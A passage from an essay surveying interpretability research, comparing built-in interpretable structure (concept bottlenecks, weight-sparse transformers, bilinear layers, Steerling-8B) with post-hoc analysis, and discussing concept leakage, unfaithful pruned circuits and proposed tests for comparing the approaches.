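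Sutton's argument against hand-built knowledge also applies to architectures that force a network to use human concepts. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, object that such architectures typically need labelled examples of every concept and are less accurate than networks that learn their own concepts. They propose instead changing the form of a network's layers to make its learned concepts easier to read, without prescribing what those concepts should be.

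Experiments on BERT by Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues support the objection. Promoting a syntactic attention pattern that the models learn on their own made them worse at language-understanding tasks.

### The case for building in

The best-known argument for building interpretability in comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that explaining opaque models after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice, and that designers should build interpretable models from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model, and objects that most people never try to build an interpretable one.

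The argument for building structure in is strongest where an interpretable model can match the opaque one, which nobody has shown for the leading language models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a reason to try anyway. Ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so the model's parts need not match units people understand. Equally accurate models can also work differently inside, so an explanation found after training depends on which model the run happened to produce. If designers fix the readable part in advance, it stays the same from run to run.

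The standard design of this kind is the concept bottleneck, which Koh and others introduced in 2020. One part of the network predicts concepts with human names, and a second part predicts the answer from those concepts. For example, a network might first estimate whether a bird has a red wing and a hooked beak, then use these estimates to name the species. A person can check the estimates and correct any that are wrong. As *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains, designers can train the second part on the true concept labels, train the first part and then train the second on its predictions, or train both together.

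Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, put a version of this into a language model with eight billion weights, Steerling-8B. Just before the output, a module splits the score of each possible token into three parts:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The module has more than 33,000 named concepts, and another program labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. It also has unnamed concepts, because no fixed list can cover everything in a text. On average, the model scored within about 10% of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Since those models also differed in data and training, this comparison doesn't isolate the module's effect on performance. In smaller experiments with and without the module, Madsen and colleagues found that it reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale.

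### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Weight-sparse transformers restrict the connections and leave the concepts to training. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, each neuron has many connections and often responds to several unrelated things. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which nearly all the weights are zero, described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A network with so few connections can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

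Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, and for each task they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code.

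One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has only 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and nine connections:

1. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value.
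3. At the end of the quoted text, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, so the model outputs the matching mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a high average indicates a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused the sparse model to make errors, as expected from the circuit.

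Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Making a sparse model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it more capable and easier to interpret. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a model that competes with the best.

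### Layers without an activation function

Bilinear layers cost much less but make less of the network readable. Many current language models use gated layers, which compute two weighted sums of the input, pass one of them through an activation function, and multiply the results. The activation function makes it hard to tell from the weights which inputs work together. A bilinear layer leaves it out, so each unit computes

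output = (w · x)(v · x)

Here x is the input, and w and v are lists of learned weights. Multiplying this out gives a sum over pairs of inputs, and a matrix can record how much each pair contributes. For any direction in the layer's output, Pearce and colleagues break this matrix down into separate patterns:

output = λ₁(u₁ · x)² + λ₂(u₂ · x)² + …

Each u is a pattern in the input (an eigenvector), and each λ sets its strength and sign. The formula is exact, and researchers can calculate it from the weights without running the model.

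Suppose a is 1 if the current word is a negation such as "not", and b is 1 if the text so far suggests a negative word. A unit that computes 2ab is active only when both are present. It has two patterns, because

2ab = ½(a + b)² − ½(a − b)²

The terms cancel if only one input is present (½ − ½ = 0) and give 2 if both are (2 − 0 = 2). Pearce and colleagues found a circuit like this in a six-layer model trained on simple stories. When the context suggests a negative word and the current word is "not", the circuit promotes positive words such as "good". The circuit had one large positive λ (0.62) and one large negative λ (−0.66).

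The researchers picked this circuit as a clear example, but a broader test gave similar results. In language models with up to 335 million weights, two patterns were enough to approximate most of the layer's output features, with a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active. For handwritten digits, the main patterns often resembled pen strokes and were similar across training runs.

A small model with standard gated layers needed 6% less data than a bilinear one to reach the same loss, but the two performed almost equally well when trained for the same amount of time. Pearce and colleagues converted an existing model with 1.1 billion weights to bilinear layers by gradually removing the activation function during 400 million tokens of further training. The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a model that received the same training without the change. This result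 is evidence against the claim in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) that bilinear models require training from scratch, which the paper bases on the fact that deployed models still use gated layers by default.

Interpreting a bilinear layer still requires knowing which output directions are meaningful. In language models, Pearce and colleagues got these directions from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Building in bilinear structure therefore made the search for learned features easier but did not replace it.

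### A selected sample of successes

Researchers mostly find structures they already knew about. A structural probe can only find the kind of tree that its training examples contain. Any structures that nobody has named may go unnoticed, so a list of successes doesn't show how much of a typical network people can understand. Research on sparse models has the same problem. Gao and colleagues wrote the tasks by hand and chose three circuits for close study because those circuits looked simple.

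Sampling parts of a network at random avoids this problem. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, sampled nonzero weights from the fully connected layers of four models. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". They scored each rule as follows:

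score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Recovery is the share of the damage undone by restoring the weight only where the rule applies. Inverse is the share undone by restoring it everywhere else. If the two are 80% and 10%, the score is 0.8. A rule passed if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. The strictest test required a reliably high average on ten new samples of text.

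| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models did much better even though nobody selected the behaviour in advance. But most of their nonzero weights also failed, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does.

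For dense models, the result supports the objection, although single weights may be the wrong unit to study. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons in ordinary language models describe the models' activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. They also used the neurons to trace circuits that affect the output. A similar survey of randomly chosen neurons or groups of neurons would therefore be a fairer test of looking for structure.

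### Right answers without the textbook form

A second objection is that a model can do a task correctly even if its internals don't have the expected form. This was true of PET, whose layers don't sort signals by symmetry, and of the many modular-addition networks without clean circles. A researcher who looked only for that form would wrongly conclude that these models had failed to learn the structure.

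Researchers can test for what the structure does without assuming its form. They may also need different coordinates to find it, as with the networks that learned modular multiplication. But a sufficiently flexible search can find a pattern in almost anything, so a new description should predict something the researchers didn't use to find it, such as which inputs will cause errors.

For some purposes, the form doesn't matter. An engineer who needs stable forces can measure the symmetry error directly. But someone who wants to know whether a model will behave well on unfamiliar inputs can't test them all, so knowing how the model works would help.

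### Features that are easy to overlook

Interpretability tools are also biased towards some features over others. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several features at once, each with its own output. In the simplest experiment, a fully connected network received 32 ones and zeros. The easy output copied one of these inputs, and the hard output indicated whether the number of ones among four others was odd. The inputs were independent, both outputs mattered equally, and the network learned both perfectly.

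Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature could explain, and found that the easy feature explained far more. When they kept only the two directions along which activity varied most, the easy output remained perfect but the hard output fell to chance, and they needed at least four directions to recover it. A researcher who plotted the first two directions would find two neat clusters that depended only on the easy feature, and could miss half of what the network does.

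Yet the network used both features. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted its activity along the hard feature's direction, the output for the hard feature flipped and the output for the easy one did not change. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between them but did not close it. Common features were also represented more strongly than rare ones, and transformers showed similar preferences. Exceptions included image networks with residual connections, which represented shape more strongly than colour in pictures of single objects even though colour was easier to learn.

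Sparse autoencoders are trained to minimise the squared error in reconstructing a model's activity, which favours features with large variation. Lampinen and colleagues raise this as a likely problem but did not test it. They did test a method for comparing models, and found that two networks that computed hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. High similarity between training runs may therefore mostly reflect easy features.

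Interventions are the best reply to this objection, since they test whether a feature affects the output, regardless of how much of the network's activity it accounts for. But the intervention on the hard feature was possible only because the experimenters knew which feature to look for. In a language model, a researcher would first have to suspect that such a feature exists.

Tools can also misrepresent how a model combines its features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested a popular circuit-tracing tool on a toy network whose workings were known. The tool could replace a calculation of several steps with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same answers. Even perfect features might not be enough to read a dense model. According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, large weights can connect features that never occur together, making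 the model appear to have functions it doesn't have. Sparse training addresses this problem by leaving the model with few connections.

### Information that leaks past the labels

Building in named concepts doesn't guarantee that the network will use them as intended. Suppose two bird species both have red wings, and the part of a concept bottleneck model that predicts concepts gives "red wing" a probability of 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other. Both count as a yes, but the part that predicts the species can use the difference to tell them apart. The "red wing" value then carries information beyond whether the wing is red, which researchers call leakage.

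*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by comparing a model's accuracy with the best accuracy that any model could reach using the true concepts:

leakage = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy, 0)

If two equally common species have identical concept labels, guessing the species from the labels alone is right at most 50% of the time. A model that gets 80% right therefore has a leakage of 30 percentage points. Leakage also undermines the main practical benefit of the design, which is that a person can correct a concept by hand. The correction removes the hidden information, so the model may become less accurate.

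*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that a model can predict its concepts accurately and still rely on information that the concept names don't describe. A more revealing test is to train the model with the concept labels shuffled among the images, so that they contain no information about the answer. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), an existing design called LF-CBM was almost as accurate with shuffled labels as with real ones, so its concept names evidently had little to do with its success. With shuffled labels, a "hard" bottleneck, which rounds each concept to yes or no, stayed at or near chance.

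Rounding helps, but a network can also bypass the concepts altogether. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by how much extra information their concepts carried about the answer. The design with the lowest (best) score, 0.002, predicts the answer directly from the image, while an ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such bypasses as a form of leakage, so a test that examines only the concepts can give the best score to the design that leaks most.

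Madsen and colleagues describe the same danger in language models, where a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. To discourage this, they often replaced the predicted concepts with the correct ones during training. They report that 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to Steerling-8B's scores came through the concept module. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the output depends on concepts people can read.

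The labels were reasonable but imperfect. An automated judge gave them an average score of 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the words each concept promotes. This score doesn't measure any additional information in how strongly a concept is active. The module also comes just before the output, so the layers that determine which concepts are active are still an ordinary transformer.

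### Circuits that pruning creates

Sparse models have no labels for information to leak past, but the circuits researchers extract from them can still mislead. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from Anthropic's fellowship programme, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than dense ones. It then applied the same kind of pruning to a nonsense task, in which the model must output "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, while the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10. Since training would not have taught the model the nonsense rule, pruning must have created much of that circuit by removing parts that would normally change the result.

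Another test resembles the experiments on forming questions, because its examples fit two rules. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun has the same gender as the first name and the opposite gender to the second. The examples used for pruning always contained one man and one woman, so either rule worked. When both people have the same gender, only the first rule works. The full model was right in 81% of these cases, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong, so they had followed a rule that the full model did not.

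Some nodes also responded to different things before and after pruning. These results count against the pruning method, not sparse training. The replication set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activity, which tends to give larger circuits and may be more faithful. Gao and colleagues had already checked that removing their circuits from the full model severely damaged its performance. Their successful predictions of failures on long lists are stronger evidence, because those failures occurred in the unpruned model.

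### Adding only what is missing

A compromise is to check what a trained model has learned and then build in only the structure it did not learn. PET's richer angular inputs are one example, and short convolutions in language models are similar.

These additions improve performance, but a model can learn a structure well and still be hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues have an early method for interpreting such a model. They train a sparse model alongside the existing dense one and connect the two with "bridges", which translate each layer's activity from one model to the other. The sparse model then serves as an interpretable version of the dense one.

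To test this, Gao and colleagues changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and used a bridge to transfer the change to a four-layer dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output a single mark where a double one was correct. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. They suggest building bridges only for narrow but important kinds of behaviour, such as deception, because covering everything a leading model does would take too many resources.

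The middle course, diagnosing what a model lacks and then building it in, is only as reliable as the tools used for the diagnosis. If a tool overlooks features that are hard to compute, researchers may add something the model already has or miss what it lacks. Madsen and colleagues also argue that constraints work best while a network is first forming its representations, and that adding them later gives weaker guarantees. Converting an ordinary model to bilinear layers suggests that some changes can wait, but that conversion changed the form of a calculation, not the concepts involved.

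### Tests that could decide between them

Two measurements would make the approaches comparable. One is the share of a model's behaviour that an explanation covers, on inputs that nobody selected because they were easy to explain. The other is how accurately the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. Madsen and colleagues include both in their definition of an interpretable model, and state the second as

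|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the largest error they allow. In Steerling-8B, the error is zero if someone changes a concept's contribution inside the final module, because the module only adds contributions together. This is useful for controlling the model, but it follows from the design and doesn't test whether the concept's name is right. A harder test would change the input instead. For example, researchers could remove every reference to sport from a text and predict how the "sports" concept and the output will change.

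A fair comparison would also have to account for computation. The 16-fold difference in circuit size is between models with equal loss, but the sparse models needed far more computation. A dense model given the same computation would be much more capable, and its extra abilities would also need explaining. Researchers could train dense, sparse and bilinear models on the same data, choose behaviours at random, and give separate teams the same amount of time to predict the effects of interventions on new inputs.

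There would be little reason to build structure in if the predictions were about as good for dense models. The case for it would be much stronger if the predictions were clearly better with built-in structure and stayed better in larger models without growing drawbacks. Madsen and colleagues report that their measures of interpretability improved with scale, but training directly encouraged three of the four. So far, the most direct comparison is the survey of single weights, in which 9.6% passed in a sparse model and 1.5% in a dense one trained on the same stories. This result favours building structure in, but only for small models and for a unit of analysis that suits sparse networks.
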